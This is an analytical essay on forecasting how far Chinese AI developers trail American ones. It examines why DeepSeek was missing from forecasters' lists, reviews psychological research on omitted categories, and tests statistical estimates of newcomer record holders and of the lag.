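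Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. The several well-known researchers who have returned from the United States to lead Chinese teams are therefore misleading examples. Chinese labs pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones and can offer less computing power for experiments. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff.

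People overestimate how much China's data helps its AI developers. The country's population and surveillance systems produce a great deal of it, but Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of the text on the web, and the big Chinese platforms keep outsiders from collecting their data. Chinese and American developers therefore start with much the same, mostly Western, material. Raw data also matters less than it did. Qian cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that the later stages of training, which need specialised data, will take 55% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power by late 2026, up from about 5% in early 2024.

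The LessWrong author treated China's ambitions as evidence of its achievements. When commenters disputed that China was ahead, the author cited the government's "Made in China 2025" plan and a 2018 newspaper article about China's aim of leading the world in AI by 2030. Some of Asia Society's evidence has a different flaw, which is that it treats use as a sign of capability. Asia Society notes that four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that resells access to many models, were Chinese in April 2026. Epoch AI warns that most people who use Claude probably don't go through OpenRouter, so OpenRouter's rankings exaggerate the Chinese share, and cheap models can be popular without being the best.

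Qian thinks the underlying cause is anxiety. She says many people are "still living in the DeepSeek shock" and notice whatever confirms their fear of losing. She worries that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against slowing down, because no lead will ever feel large enough. Her account of the errors is convincing, but she offers less evidence that anxiety causes them. Some people may raise the alarm because they benefit from it. Transformer describes how technology and defence companies used the Chinese threat to resist regulation or win military contracts, which self-interest could explain without anxiety.

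The expectation of parity sometimes had a basis in the data. The lag on release days fell from 14 months in May 2024 to just over four in January 2025, and extending that trend would have put parity at about May 2025. By December the lag was back up to eight months.

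## Why was DeepSeek missing from forecasters' lists?

In October 2024, when RAND asked whether a Chinese organisation would reach Arena's top three within a year, it gave Alibaba, 01.AI and Zhipu "or others" as examples. DeepSeek, which wasn't named, did so fifteen weeks later. The omission didn't affect the scoring, because RAND counted any organisation that met its criteria, but it may have affected the forecasts. People often judge a country's chances by thinking about particular companies, and if they leave out a strong one, their estimate for the country may be too low.

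### Who else left it out

Other Western lists from the period also omitted DeepSeek. A December 2024 question on Good Judgment Open about which company would lead Arena named no Chinese developer. On Polymarket in early January 2025, DeepSeek fell under an "Other" option priced at 2%. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the 16 that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. 01.AI and MiniMax joined later, but DeepSeek did not.

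DeepSeek did appear on a Chinese list. It was among the companies that signed the safety commitments an industry alliance in China published in December 2024. Western lists added DeepSeek as soon as R1 came out. One Polymarket question covering the period from 23 January 2025, three days after the release, had DeepSeek in its title.

### What was public by October 2024

DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had announced its plans well over a year earlier. *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), an interview with the fund's founder, Liang Wenfeng, in the Chinese business publication 暗涌Waves, described High-Flyer as an AI giant that few people see. It put the cost of entering the field at 50 million yuan (about $7 million) and of one training run at around 10 million yuan. Liang said his company was one of the best candidates to build large models.

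High-Flyer also had the chips. KrASIA's *LLM prices hit rock bottom in China* reported that it owned more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100, the generation before the H100. An A100 can do 312 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers. At 30% of that speed, a plausible rate for a large training run, 10,000 of them could have completed the 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations that V3 later required in about six weeks:

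3.3 × 10²⁴ / (10,000 × 312 × 10¹² × 0.3) ≈ 3.5 million seconds ≈ 41 days

Training a model with as much compute as GPT-4, roughly 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, would have taken High-Flyer's chips eight and a half months. Anyone who assumed that a competitor had to match GPT-4's training compute could therefore have known about those chips and still dismissed the company.

DeepSeek became much better known in China in May 2024. On 6 May it released V2, priced at 2 yuan (about $0.28) per million output tokens. ByteDance announced a price of 0.8 yuan per million tokens on 15 May, and Alibaba undercut it on 21 May. Four hours later, Baidu made two of its models free, according to KrASIA, which named V2 as the catalyst for the price war. Yicai Global's *Tencent, iFlytek Join China's LLM Price War* listed High-Flyer among the companies that had cut prices. In June, *Igniting a price war in the Chinese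 large-scale model market* (Zhao, 2024) called DeepSeek the "dark horse" of large models.

Readers who followed the price war through headlines and summaries could easily have missed DeepSeek. The headline of Lim (2024), in *The race to lead China's AI sector heats up*, mentioned ByteDance, Alibaba and Baidu. The summary of Caixin Global's *Chinese Tech Giants Bet Big on AI to Boost Cloud Business* (2024) added Tencent and described the price cuts as competition for cloud customers. DeepSeek had started the price war but had no large cloud business, so it was easy to leave out of such coverage.

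A low price doesn't show that a model is good, but DeepSeek also ranked well on Arena. In July 2024 the company reported that an updated V2 was eleventh overall, the highest of any open model, and third in both coding and difficult prompts. RAND opened its question about the same leaderboard less than three months later.

### A failure to look, or thin evidence?

Forecasters who left DeepSeek off their lists of serious Chinese developers mostly hadn't looked at the available information. It was public, much of it was in English, and Arena's rankings included the company. RAND's examples were still sensible. In mid-October, 01.AI's Yi-Lightning reached sixth place on Arena, higher than DeepSeek's V2 had ranked in July, and RAND never claimed that its list was complete.

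There was much less evidence that DeepSeek would reach the top three. It had to climb from around eleventh place while American companies kept releasing better models, and in early October it had not yet shown a reasoning model. A forecaster who knew everything above could reasonably have given DeepSeek about a 10% chance.

The excuse weakened over the following weeks. On 20 November DeepSeek released a preview of R1 and claimed results close to those of OpenAI's o1-preview on difficult mathematics. A week later the newsletter ChinaTalk published a translated interview with Liang, whose title described DeepSeek as the quiet giant leading China's AI race. DeepSeek released V3 in late December. Yet the consensus on RAND's platform was slightly lower three days after the preview than at the end of October, and it was still only 30% when the question closed, perhaps because some forecasters had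 not returned to the site.

People's recollections differ on how visible DeepSeek was. A commenter on *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?* thought almost nobody had heard of the company before V3, so forecasting rapid Chinese progress would have meant predicting that some unknown lab would appear from nowhere, which felt too vague to be worth doing. This is probably fair for an English-language forum, but Chinese business readers had known of the company since at least the price war. The commenter conceded that people could have spoken up in the weeks between V3 and R1.

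The news outlet Semafor (2025) reviewed its predictions for that year and admitted that it had missed cheap Chinese models. It wrote that there had been signs in 2024 "for those willing to look", and that researchers and at least one investor had seen them. It argued in its defence that the stock market had missed them too, but this is a weak defence because investors had a month to read DeepSeek's V3 paper before Nvidia's shares fell.

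### The car that would not start

Psychologists had studied this kind of omission long before. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) used a fault tree showing the reasons a car might fail to start. Engineers use these diagrams to estimate how often a complex system will fail. This one had six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for "all other problems". People estimated how many failures out of 100 belonged to each branch.

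Some people saw a tree with three of the named branches missing. Faults from those branches, such as ignition faults, now belonged under "all other problems", so the estimate for that branch should have risen by the total the three branches received in the full tree. The table gives the students' average estimates as percentages.

| Branch | Full tree | Without starting system, ignition and vandalism | Without battery, fuel and engine |
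|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | – |
| Starting system | 19.5 | – | 35.7 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | – |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | – | 34.3 |
| Other engine problems | 7.6 | 11.6 | – |
| Vandalism | 5.1 | – | 7.3 |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 |
| Correct figure for all other problems | 7.8 | 46.8 | 61.1 |

In the first shortened tree, the share given to "all other problems" should have risen by 39 points but rose by about 6. In the second, it should have risen by 53 points but rose by 15. Most of the removed branches' share went to the branches people could still see, so the battery's share rose from 26% to 43% although nothing about batteries had changed.

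Experienced mechanics made the same mistake to a lesser degree. Heuer (1999) reports in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* that their estimate for "all other problems" rose by only half as much as it should have. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* likewise found that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate but still didn't adjust fully.

*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested three explanations. People may not think of causes that nobody mentions (availability), they may be unsure which problems belong in which branch (ambiguity), or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important (credibility). Such trust can be reasonable. A forecaster who assumed that RAND's staff had named the most likely Chinese companies was using the list as evidence, though it turned out to be misleading.

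### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed a general account of such effects. In their theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has a certain amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is

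P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s(A) and s(B) are the support for each. If A is a general description that covers two separate cases, A₁ and A₂, then

s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

Naming the cases, which psychologists call unpacking, brings them to mind or makes them seem more important, so the total support usually rises. Unpacking A raises A's judged probability, and unpacking B lowers it.

For example, students estimated, on average, a 58% chance that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a natural cause. Estimates for the separate causes were 22% for heart disease, 18% for cancer and 33% for all other natural causes, for a total of 73%.

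The students may have assumed that the researcher had a reason for mentioning cancer. To rule this out, Tversky and Koehler asked people to take the last digit of their own telephone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. People knew the researcher hadn't chosen their digit, but the average estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

Later work found limits to the theory. The theory implies that when there are only two possibilities, their judged probabilities add up to 100%, but *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment* (Idson, Krantz and colleagues, 2001) found totals both above and below that. Unpacking a category doesn't always raise its judged probability. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues found in 2004 that naming typical examples made little difference, and that naming unusual ones could lower the estimate.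 People who read "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease" seemed to judge the whole category by those weak examples.

### What this predicts for RAND's question

In RAND's question, A is "a Chinese organisation reaches the top three" and B is "none does". Suppose a forecaster gives Alibaba, 01.AI and Zhipu 10 units of support each, "others" 5, and "none does" 95:

35 / (35 + 95) ≈ 27%

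This equals the consensus at the end of October, although the units are invented. Now suppose that RAND had also named DeepSeek, that the forecaster gave it 10 units as well, and that the remaining "others" kept 3:

43 / (43 + 95) ≈ 31%

The forecast improves only slightly. To reach 50%, DeepSeek would have needed 62 units, twice as many as the three named companies together. A missing name can therefore explain a few percentage points, but forecasters would have gone above 50% only if they had believed DeepSeek was exceptionally strong.

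The theory also predicts that RAND's three examples raised the forecast compared with a question worded only as "a Chinese organisation". But if forecasters thought 01.AI and Zhipu were weak, the findings of Sloman and colleagues suggest that the examples lowered it. RAND's introduction also described OpenAI and Anthropic as having dominated the top places, which should have added support to "none does".

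How much support DeepSeek got as one of the "others" depended on the forecaster. Brenner and Koehler extended the theory by dividing the support for a general description into separate contributions from each case it covers. A forecaster who had never heard of DeepSeek would have given it no support of its own, while one who had followed the price war might have given it almost as much as if RAND had named it.

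The outcome can't show which of these things happened. Nobody gave a similar group of forecasters the same question with DeepSeek's name in it, and events that an unbiased crowd forecasts at 30% should still happen about three times in ten. Even a proper experiment would have had too few people to detect a small effect reliably. If RAND had split its 88 forecasters into two equal groups, and individual forecasts typically varied by 20 points around the average, only a difference of about eight points or more would have stood out from chance, and the effect in the example above is four points.

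The car experiment also differs from RAND's question because people had to divide 100 failures among the branches, so any they didn't assign to "all other problems" went to the named ones. On RAND's platform, probability not given to unnamed companies could go to "no" instead. Good Judgment Open's question is a closer parallel, since forecasters divided 100% among named companies and a catch-all option. But the catch-all closed at 0% and Google won, so the question provides no evidence that forecasters made a mistake that hurt their accuracy.

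### Being right about the country without naming the company

A forecaster doesn't have to know which company will succeed. In 2023 Metaculus's forecasters gave 83% to a frontier lab appearing somewhere in China before 2026 and were right, though the bar was low. Forecasting a country can even be easier than forecasting a company. If ten Chinese developers each had an independent 4% chance of reaching the top three, none would look worth mentioning, but the chance that at least one would succeed is

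1 − 0.96¹⁰ ≈ 34%

The companies' real chances are not independent, because they all face the same chip shortage and American competitors, so the combined chance is lower. But the calculation still shows that someone who is right to dismiss each company individually can be wrong to dismiss the country.

This defence fails if the forecaster's view of the country comes from an incomplete list of developers. An analyst who followed only Alibaba, 01.AI and Zhipu in late 2024 would have missed the R1 preview and V3, the best evidence at the time of how fast Chinese models were improving. Adding DeepSeek afterwards would have fixed the problem only for a while, because the Chinese model that came closest to the frontier in July 2026 was Moonshot's Kimi K3, and RAND had not named Moonshot either.

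## How should a forecaster allow for a competitor that is not on the list?

Six Chinese developers have held the national record on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) since June 2023, and two of them, Moonshot and Z.ai, held it for the first time in 2026. Going by that history, the chance that the next record goes to a developer that has never held it is about 15%. To estimate the chance that the developer is not on the list, a forecaster can subtract from this figure the probability given to listed companies that have never held the record.

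### Who has held the Chinese record

The table uses Epoch AI's data to May 2026 and lists each model that scored higher than every earlier Chinese model. If several models came out on the same day, only the highest-scoring one counts.

| Record | Date | Developer | Model | Score | First record for this developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | June 2023 | Baichuan | Baichuan1-7B | 89.8 | Yes |
| 2 | September 2023 | Baichuan | Baichuan2-13B | 102.4 | No |
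| 3 | September 2023 | Alibaba | Qwen-14B | 112.4 | Yes |
| 4 | November 2023 | 01.AI | Yi-34B | 117.4 | Yes |
| 5 | May 2024 | DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V2 | 124.4 | Yes |
| 6 | June 2024 | Alibaba | Qwen2-72B | 125.7 | No |
| 7 | September 2024 | Alibaba | Qwen2.5-72B | 129.4 | No |
| 8 | December 2024 | DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 | 133.1 | No |
| 9 | January 2025 | DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | 139.9 | No |
| 10 | May 2025 | DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 (update) | 142.2 | No |
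| 11 | July 2025 | Alibaba | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 145.8 | No |
| 12 | December 2025 | DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 146.5 | No |
| 13 | January 2026 | Moonshot | Kimi K2.5 | 148.2 | Yes |
| 14 | March 2026 | Alibaba | Qwen3.6 Plus | 149.1 | No |
| 15 | April 2026 | Z.ai | GLM-5.1 | 149.9 | Yes |
| 16 | April 2026 | Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 | No |

Alibaba and DeepSeek have five records each, Moonshot and the Beijing start-up Baichuan have two each, and 01.AI and Z.ai have one each. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max and Moonshot's Kimi K3 set further records in May and July 2026. The table omits these two records because their scores come from later editions of the index, but they are useful for testing the estimates.

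DeepSeek held the record in May 2024, five months before RAND asked its question about Arena. A list of past record holders would have included DeepSeek but not Zhipu, which RAND named. Epoch AI had not yet published the index, so a forecaster would have needed another ranking, such as Arena's, to make the list.

The leader now changes more often. Among Chinese developers, DeepSeek led for seven months from the release of V3, while Z.ai led for 13 days in April 2026. Worldwide, GPT-4 led for about a year, and no later model has led for much more than three months, according to Epoch AI.

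### Three estimates of the chance of a newcomer

A newcomer here means a developer that has never held the Chinese record, however well known it is.

The Good–Turing estimate comes from wartime codebreaking, and biologists use it to judge how likely the next animal they catch is to belong to a species they haven't seen. It divides the number of developers that appear once by the number of records:

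2 / 16 = 12.5%

Removing one record at a time shows why this works. Z.ai has only one record, so someone who had seen only the other 15 would have counted it as a newcomer. The same is true of 01.AI. Removing any of the other 14 records leaves its developer in the table.

The rule of succession, which goes back to the French mathematician Laplace, uses how often a record went to a newcomer:

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

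where s is the number of newcomers among n records. Baichuan's first record was bound to count as new because the table begins there. That leaves 15 records and five newcomers, so the estimate is 6/17, or 35%. The added 1 and 2 reflect an assumption that every rate from 0% to 100% was equally likely before any records existed. They make little difference here, since the plain frequency is 33%.

Hoppe's urn, named after the mathematician Fred Hoppe, starts with one black ball of weight θ. Anyone who draws the black ball puts it back and adds a ball of a new colour, with weight 1. Anyone who draws a coloured ball puts it back with another of the same colour. If each colour is a developer and each draw is a record, the chance of a newcomer after n records is

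θ / (θ + n)

The chance falls as records accumulate, and developers with many records become more likely to win again. To find θ, a forecaster can choose the value at which the expected number of developers equals the actual number:

θ/θ + θ/(θ + 1) + … + θ/(θ + 15) = 6

The solution is almost exactly 3, which gives 3/19, or 16%.

A newcomer is much more likely to set a record within a year than to set the next one, because records came every 2.3 months on average, or about five a year. The table also gives results from a test on the 11 records after September 2024, including the two from later editions. Each method forecast each record using only the records before it. Newcomers set two of the 11.

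| Method | Newcomer at the next record | At least one newcomer in the next five | Newcomers expected in the test (actual: 2) | Brier score in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good–Turing | 12.5% | 49% | 1.5 | 0.16 |
| Hoppe's urn | 16% | 54% | 1.9 | 0.17 |
| Rule of succession | 35% | 85% | 4.1 | 0.21 |

The rule of succession predicted twice as many newcomers as there were, because it assumes a constant rate. Newcomers set three of the four records that followed Baichuan's first, but only two of the next 11. Hoppe's urn allows for such a decline and came closest to the actual total. The Brier scores are much less informative, since a forecaster who said 10% every time would also have scored 0.16.

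### Where the estimates fail

Sixteen records are too few for a precise estimate. Any θ from about 1 to 8 is reasonably compatible with six developers in 16 records, and over that range the urn's estimate runs from 6% to 33%. The Good–Turing estimate depends on just two developers, each with one record. Just before Kimi K2.6 came out, Moonshot also had only one record, and the estimate was 3/15, or 20%.

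A missing score can have a similar effect. Epoch AI lists 01.AI's Yi-Lightning, which ranked sixth on Arena in October 2024, without a score. If Yi-Lightning had outscored Qwen2.5-72B, 01.AI would have two records, and the Good–Turing estimate would be 1/17, or 6%. ByteDance has no scored models, so it can't appear in the table even if it once had the best Chinese model.

Revisions to the index also change which models set records. In Epoch AI's December 2025 edition, Qwen3-Max set a record that September by leading Alibaba's own July model by 0.02 points. That lead disappears in the May 2026 edition. In a later edition, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, overtakes Qwen3-Max, so Moonshot's first record would come two months earlier than in the table.

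The records also aren't independent, although all three methods treat them much as if they were. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, so its records in December 2024 and January 2025 partly reflect a single success. One remedy is to count each unbroken run of records by one developer only once. That leaves 12 runs, three of them by developers that had only one. The Good–Turing and urn estimates both rise to 25%, and the rule of succession's rises to 46%. These are now estimates of the chance that a newcomer takes over when the lead next changes hands.

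Hoppe's urn has two weaknesses. It counts old records as heavily as recent ones, so it gives Baichuan an 11% chance of setting the next record, the same as Moonshot, although Baichuan has not set one since September 2023. It also assumes an endless supply of possible newcomers, but only a limited number of Chinese companies have enough chips to compete. Epoch AI estimates that training Baichuan's first record-setting model took 5.0 × 10²² operations and training Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴, 116 times as many.

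Suppose instead that only seven companies could ever set a record, all equally likely to do so. After 16 records, the expected number of companies to have set at least one would be 6.4, close to the actual six. The seventh company would have a 1/7, or 14%, chance of setting the next record, similar to the urn's figure. But once it had set one, the chance of another newcomer would be zero, while the urn would still give about 15%.

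### What a missing rival does to the best score

A forecaster may care only about how good the best Chinese model will be, not which company leads. An incomplete list of developers then makes the forecast too low, because the best of many scores tends to be higher than the best of a few.

Suppose that rivals' scores on a future date are independent and follow a normal distribution, with equal means and a spread (standard deviation) of 3 ECI points. The expected best score is above the mean by 0.85 spreads for three rivals and by 1.54 for ten. The difference is

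3 × (1.54 − 0.85) ≈ 2.1 points

At Epoch AI's rate of 14 points a year for the frontier, this is nearly two months of progress. The next table repeats the calculation under other assumptions. In each case the forecaster has listed three rivals and left out the ones described in the table.

| Rivals left out | Points missing from the expected best score | Months of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Seven, equal to the listed three | 2.1 | 1.8 |
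| Seven, equal, with a correlation of 0.5 among all ten | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Seven, each 3 points weaker on average | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Seven, each 6 points weaker on average | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| One, equal to the listed three | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One, 3 points stronger on average | 1.7 | 1.5 |

Correlation between developers' scores shrinks the effect, because a shared cause moves them all together. Chinese developers face the same chip rules, read the same papers and may distil the same American models. If these shared factors account for half the variance in scores, only the other half makes a longer list more likely to include an unusually high score. The relevant standard deviation then falls from 3 points to 3 × √0.5, or about 2.1.

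Differences in the companies' average scores have a larger effect. Seven rivals that are typically 6 points behind almost never produce the best model, so leaving them out adds very little error. But leaving out a single company that is 3 points better than the others adds almost as much error as leaving out seven average ones. For this forecast, identifying the one strong company therefore improves accuracy more than completing the list.

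The assumed spread of 3 points may be too wide for the leading developers. In mid-June 2026, according to Epoch AI, the best scores were 153.2 for Alibaba, 152.7 for Z.ai, 151.4 for Moonshot and 149.7 for DeepSeek, a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. At that spread, the best of ten equal and independent rivals would on average score only 1.1 points higher than the best of three, or just under a month of progress.

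A few omissions would have caused errors much larger than the average. When DeepSeek released R1, it scored 10.5 points above the best model from any other Chinese developer, about nine months of progress at the recent rate. Eight days later Alibaba released Qwen2.5-Max, and the difference fell to 6.4 points. By the end of April 2025 another Alibaba model was 0.1 points behind. A forecaster who had never heard of DeepSeek would have badly underestimated China's best score in January 2025, but the error would have almost disappeared three months later.

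### Country first, then "other", then the companies

A forecaster should first estimate the chance for the country as a whole, then divide it among companies. The country's past record can inform the first estimate, including how far behind its best model has usually been and how much that gap varies. Setting the national figure first keeps it from depending on how many companies the forecaster can name.

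The forecaster should then set the probability of the catch-all option, "other", before that of any named company. Otherwise "other" gets whatever probability is left, which the experiments with car faults suggest will be too little.

The catch-all sometimes needs a large share of the probability. In RAND's question, "Others" should have had between 30% and 60% of China's total. By October 2024, four Chinese developers had set seven records, which again gives a θ of about 3. The urn would have divided the chance of the next Chinese record as follows: Alibaba 30%, Baichuan 20%, 01.AI 10%, DeepSeek 10% and newcomers 30%. RAND named only Alibaba, 01.AI and Zhipu, so Baichuan and DeepSeek's combined 30% belonged to "Others". Zhipu had no record, so an unknown part of the newcomers' 30% belonged to it and the rest to "Others".

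In the earlier made-up answer to RAND's question, "others" had 5 of China's 35 units of support, or 14%. If the three named companies kept their 30 units and "others" rose to 30–60% of China's total, the forecast would rise from 27% to between 31% and 44%. The lower end is more plausible, because a third or more of the catch-all's share came from Baichuan, which had not set a record for a year. Setting a national record is also easier than reaching Arena's top three, so the urn's shares are only a guide to how the Chinese total divides.

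The probability of "other" can be much lower when the list is longer. Suppose a question in late April 2026 asks which developer will set the next Chinese record and names Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and ByteDance. The urn gives newcomers 16%. If the forecaster assigns three quarters of that to MiniMax and ByteDance, 4% is left for newcomers that aren't on the list. Another 1% seems enough for a comeback by Baichuan or 01.AI, which aren't listed either, so "other" gets 5%.

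### Who belongs on the list

Fame is a poor test of whether to name a company. Conditions that anyone can check are better, and a company that meets either of the first two below deserves a place:

- **A recent model close to the best.** The company has held the Chinese record in the past year, or has released a model within five points of it. A good rank on another general index or on Arena should count too, because many models have no ECI score.
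- **Enough chips.** At the speed of DeepSeek's V3 run, Kimi K2.5's training compute would take about 4.9 million hours on an H800, or 2,048 chips for 100 days. If final runs take 12% to 23% of research computing, as at Z.ai and MiniMax, a company that trains one such model a year needs 22 million to 40 million GPU-hours, the output of 2,500 to 4,500 H800s running all year.
- **A team that has trained a large model from scratch.** This is more useful than the number of staff, since a threshold based on American companies would have excluded DeepSeek.

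The chip condition has to include rented chips, since MiniMax owns no training clusters. It also needs regular revision, because newer models may need more compute, but better software can get more work out of the same chips. scaling01 notes that Kimi K3 is itself at the frontier in optimising kernels, the low-level programs that determine how much of a chip's speed a model can use.

High-Flyer's 10,000 A100s could do roughly the work of 3,000 H800s, so DeepSeek would have met the chip condition well before October 2024. Its record in May 2024 also meets the condition for recent models.

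Much of this information appears in Chinese first, as High-Flyer's plans did, and a forecaster who searches only after a surprising release will find it too late. Searching on a fixed date each month is better, because records come every two to three months and can be less than two weeks apart. Useful search terms include 大模型 ("large model"), 算力 ("computing power") and 万卡 ("ten thousand cards", a common way to describe a large cluster of chips), since searching by company name will find only companies the forecaster already knows. A forecaster who records the date of each search and any new company that met a condition can later trace an omission to a missing source or a bad judgement.

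### When "other" gets too large

A forecaster who responds to a surprise like R1 by giving unnamed companies a large share in every forecast can get a much worse Brier score than one who leaves them out. Suppose the true chance of "other" is 5%. A forecast of 35%, the figure from the rule of succession, raises the expected Brier score on that option from 0.05 to 0.14, while a forecast of 0% raises it by only 0.0025.

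Metaculus's logarithmic scores penalize forecasters more severely for overlooking a competitor. A forecaster who gives 1% to something that happens gets −564 points, and one who gives it 0% would lose infinitely many. Even a forecaster who cares only about the score should therefore keep "other" above zero, but a few percentage points are enough when the list is good.

A large catch-all also makes a forecast less useful, because a government that wants to know whose models to test learns little from "40% other". If the catch-all is above about 15%, the forecaster should look for more names and move part of the probability to them. When adding a company to the list, the forecaster should subtract its share from "other" to avoid counting it twice.

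### Moonshot and Z.ai in 2026

By the end of 2025, four developers had held the Chinese record: Baichuan, Alibaba, 01.AI and DeepSeek. Moonshot set three of the next six records, Alibaba two and Z.ai one. A forecaster who considered only the four earlier record holders would have left out the developers that set four of those six records.

The estimated chances of a newcomer were also mostly too low. For the first record of 2026, the chance was 8% by the Good–Turing estimate, 12% by the urn and 31% by the rule of succession. Over all six records, the urn gave an expected total of 0.6 newcomers and about a 12% chance of two or more. The rule of succession, which had done worst over the longer test, gave an expected total of 1.8.

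The condition about recent models did better. In the May 2026 edition, the best scores at the end of 2025 were 146.5 for DeepSeek, 145.8 for Alibaba, 145.6 for Moonshot and 144.6 for Z.ai. All four were within two points of the record, and three of them set all six records that followed. But forecasters at the time had less data. The December edition included a score for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking but none for Z.ai's GLM-4.6, so anyone who relied on it alone would have added Moonshot and missed Z.ai.

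Z.ai's listing documents would have filled that gap. The company spent $216 million on research computing in a year, enough for 108 million GPU-hours at $2 each, which is well above the threshold. MiniMax's $141 million was enough for about 70 million GPU-hours, so it belonged on the list too. MiniMax had not set a record by the start of September 2026, but in February its M2.5 model came within 0.8 points of one, a difference smaller than the uncertainty in either score.

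The same conditions would have worked badly in 2023 and early 2024. Alibaba and 01.AI had no scored models before their first records, and DeepSeek had only coding models, the best of them 21 points behind. A newcomer at that time could take the lead with its first scored general model, whereas Moonshot and Z.ai came close to the record before they broke it. A forecaster would need a much larger catch-all for a field as young as China's was in 2023.

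How much an omission mattered in 2026 depended on the company and the date. A forecaster who left out Moonshot would have put the best Chinese score 3.7 points too low on the day Kimi K3 came out, a gap equal to about three months of progress. Leaving out Z.ai would have caused an error of 0.9 points in April, or about three weeks of progress. A question about the leader at the end of a quarter would not have shown this error, because Z.ai led only from 7 to 20 April.

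## Would a simple rule have forecast the gap better?

A forecaster who knew nothing about chips, distillation or Chinese politics could have predicted the lag by assuming that the seven-month average that Epoch AI found would continue. Under this rule, when an American model is the first to reach some score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a Chinese model should match that score about seven months later, and very probably between four and 14 months later, the shortest and longest lags in Epoch AI's data. For four leading American models of 2025, the rule missed the date of the match by about a month on average.

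### Why a forecast needs a baseline

Weather forecasters compare their work with crude rules such as "tomorrow will be like today". They credit a forecast with skill only if its error is smaller than the rule's:

skill = 1 − (error of the forecast / error of the rule)

A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, one that does as well as the rule has a skill of 0, and one that does worse has negative skill. Comparing forecasts with a rule is necessary because some questions are so easy that everyone does well. The crowds who gave Chinese developers almost no chance of first place on Arena earned near-perfect Brier scores, but answering 0% every time would have scored slightly better.

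AI 2027 is a less obvious case, because its forecast that China would be about six months behind in mid-2026 was close to the truth. When it came out in April 2025, Chinese models had matched six American records, on average 7.5 months after the American release (using ECI scores from September 2026). Assuming that this average lag would continue would have given a forecast nearly as good, without any need to predict that Beijing would nationalise AI research. However, Epoch AI had not yet published the ECI, so a forecaster at the time would have needed another measure.

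### Four American models of 2025

The average covers data to December 2025, so a fair test needs Chinese models that came out later. All scores in the table come from the edition of the index that Epoch AI used on 1 September 2026. A match means a Chinese model scored at least as high as the American one. The last column gives the chance that the Chinese model really was at least as good, assuming the errors in the two scores are independent and normally distributed.

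| US model | Released | Predicted match | Chinese model that matched it | Date of match | Error of the rule | Chance of a true match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (147.1) | 16 April 2025 | 16 November 2025 | Kimi K2.5 (148.2) | 27 January 2026 | 2.4 months too early | 82% |
| GPT-5 (150.0) | 7 August 2025 | 7 March 2026 | GLM-5.1 (150.9) | 7 April 2026 | 1.0 month too early | 85% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (153.1) | 18 November 2025 | 18 June 2026 | Qwen3.7-Max (153.6) | 19 May 2026 | 1.0 month too late | 62% |
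| GPT-5.2 Pro (155.1) | 11 December 2025 | 11 July 2026 | Kimi K3 (157.3) | 16 July 2026 | 0.2 months too early | 87% |

The average error is 1.1 months, and all four matches fall inside the range of four to 14 months. The prediction for o3, which has the largest error, isn't quite a forecast because the predicted date had already passed when Epoch AI's data ended. Anyone who applied the rule in January 2026 would have known the match was overdue. Without o3, the average error is 0.7 months.

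Most other estimates of the lag would have done much worse than seven months on the same four models. The four-month lag that DeepSeek's R1 seemed to establish gives an average error of 3.6 months. The two or three months that Asia Society suggested give an error of about five months, and the two years that Chinese researchers described in 2023 give an error of 16. CAISI's eight months does as well as seven, and we can't tell from four models which of the two is right. Most of these figures were estimates of the lag at the time and may not have been expected to last.

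Fitting lines to past scores is a more sophisticated method, but it can give opposite answers depending on the index. In July 2026, scaling01 fitted a trend to the Artificial Analysis index and forecast that Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027, and that Moonshot would overtake Anthropic as early as February. When scaling01 did the same with ECI, the trend implied that Chinese models would never catch up. By late November, the best Chinese model was 18 points behind on the Artificial Analysis index, so the forecast based on that index was off track.

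### How firm the test is

When Epoch AI measures the lag, it treats scores within one point as equal, but the table doesn't use this tolerance. With it, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking matched o3 on 6 November 2025, ten days before the predicted date, and the average error for the four models falls to 0.6 months. Kimi K2 Thinking qualifies by only 0.05 points, so a tiny revision could disqualify it. DeepSeek-V3.2 would then be the first to match o3, on 1 December, and the average error would hardly change.

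The tolerance also affects the upper end of the range. Without it, no Chinese model in the September scores matched GPT-4 until September 2024, 18 months after GPT-4's release. That lag is longer than Epoch AI's maximum of 14 months.

Mixing scores from different editions can also change the apparent date of a match. Comparing Gemini 3 Pro's older, higher score with the Chinese models' new ones would suggest that Qwen3.7-Max fell short and that Kimi K3 matched Gemini 3 Pro in July. The rule's date would then seem a month too early instead of a month too late.

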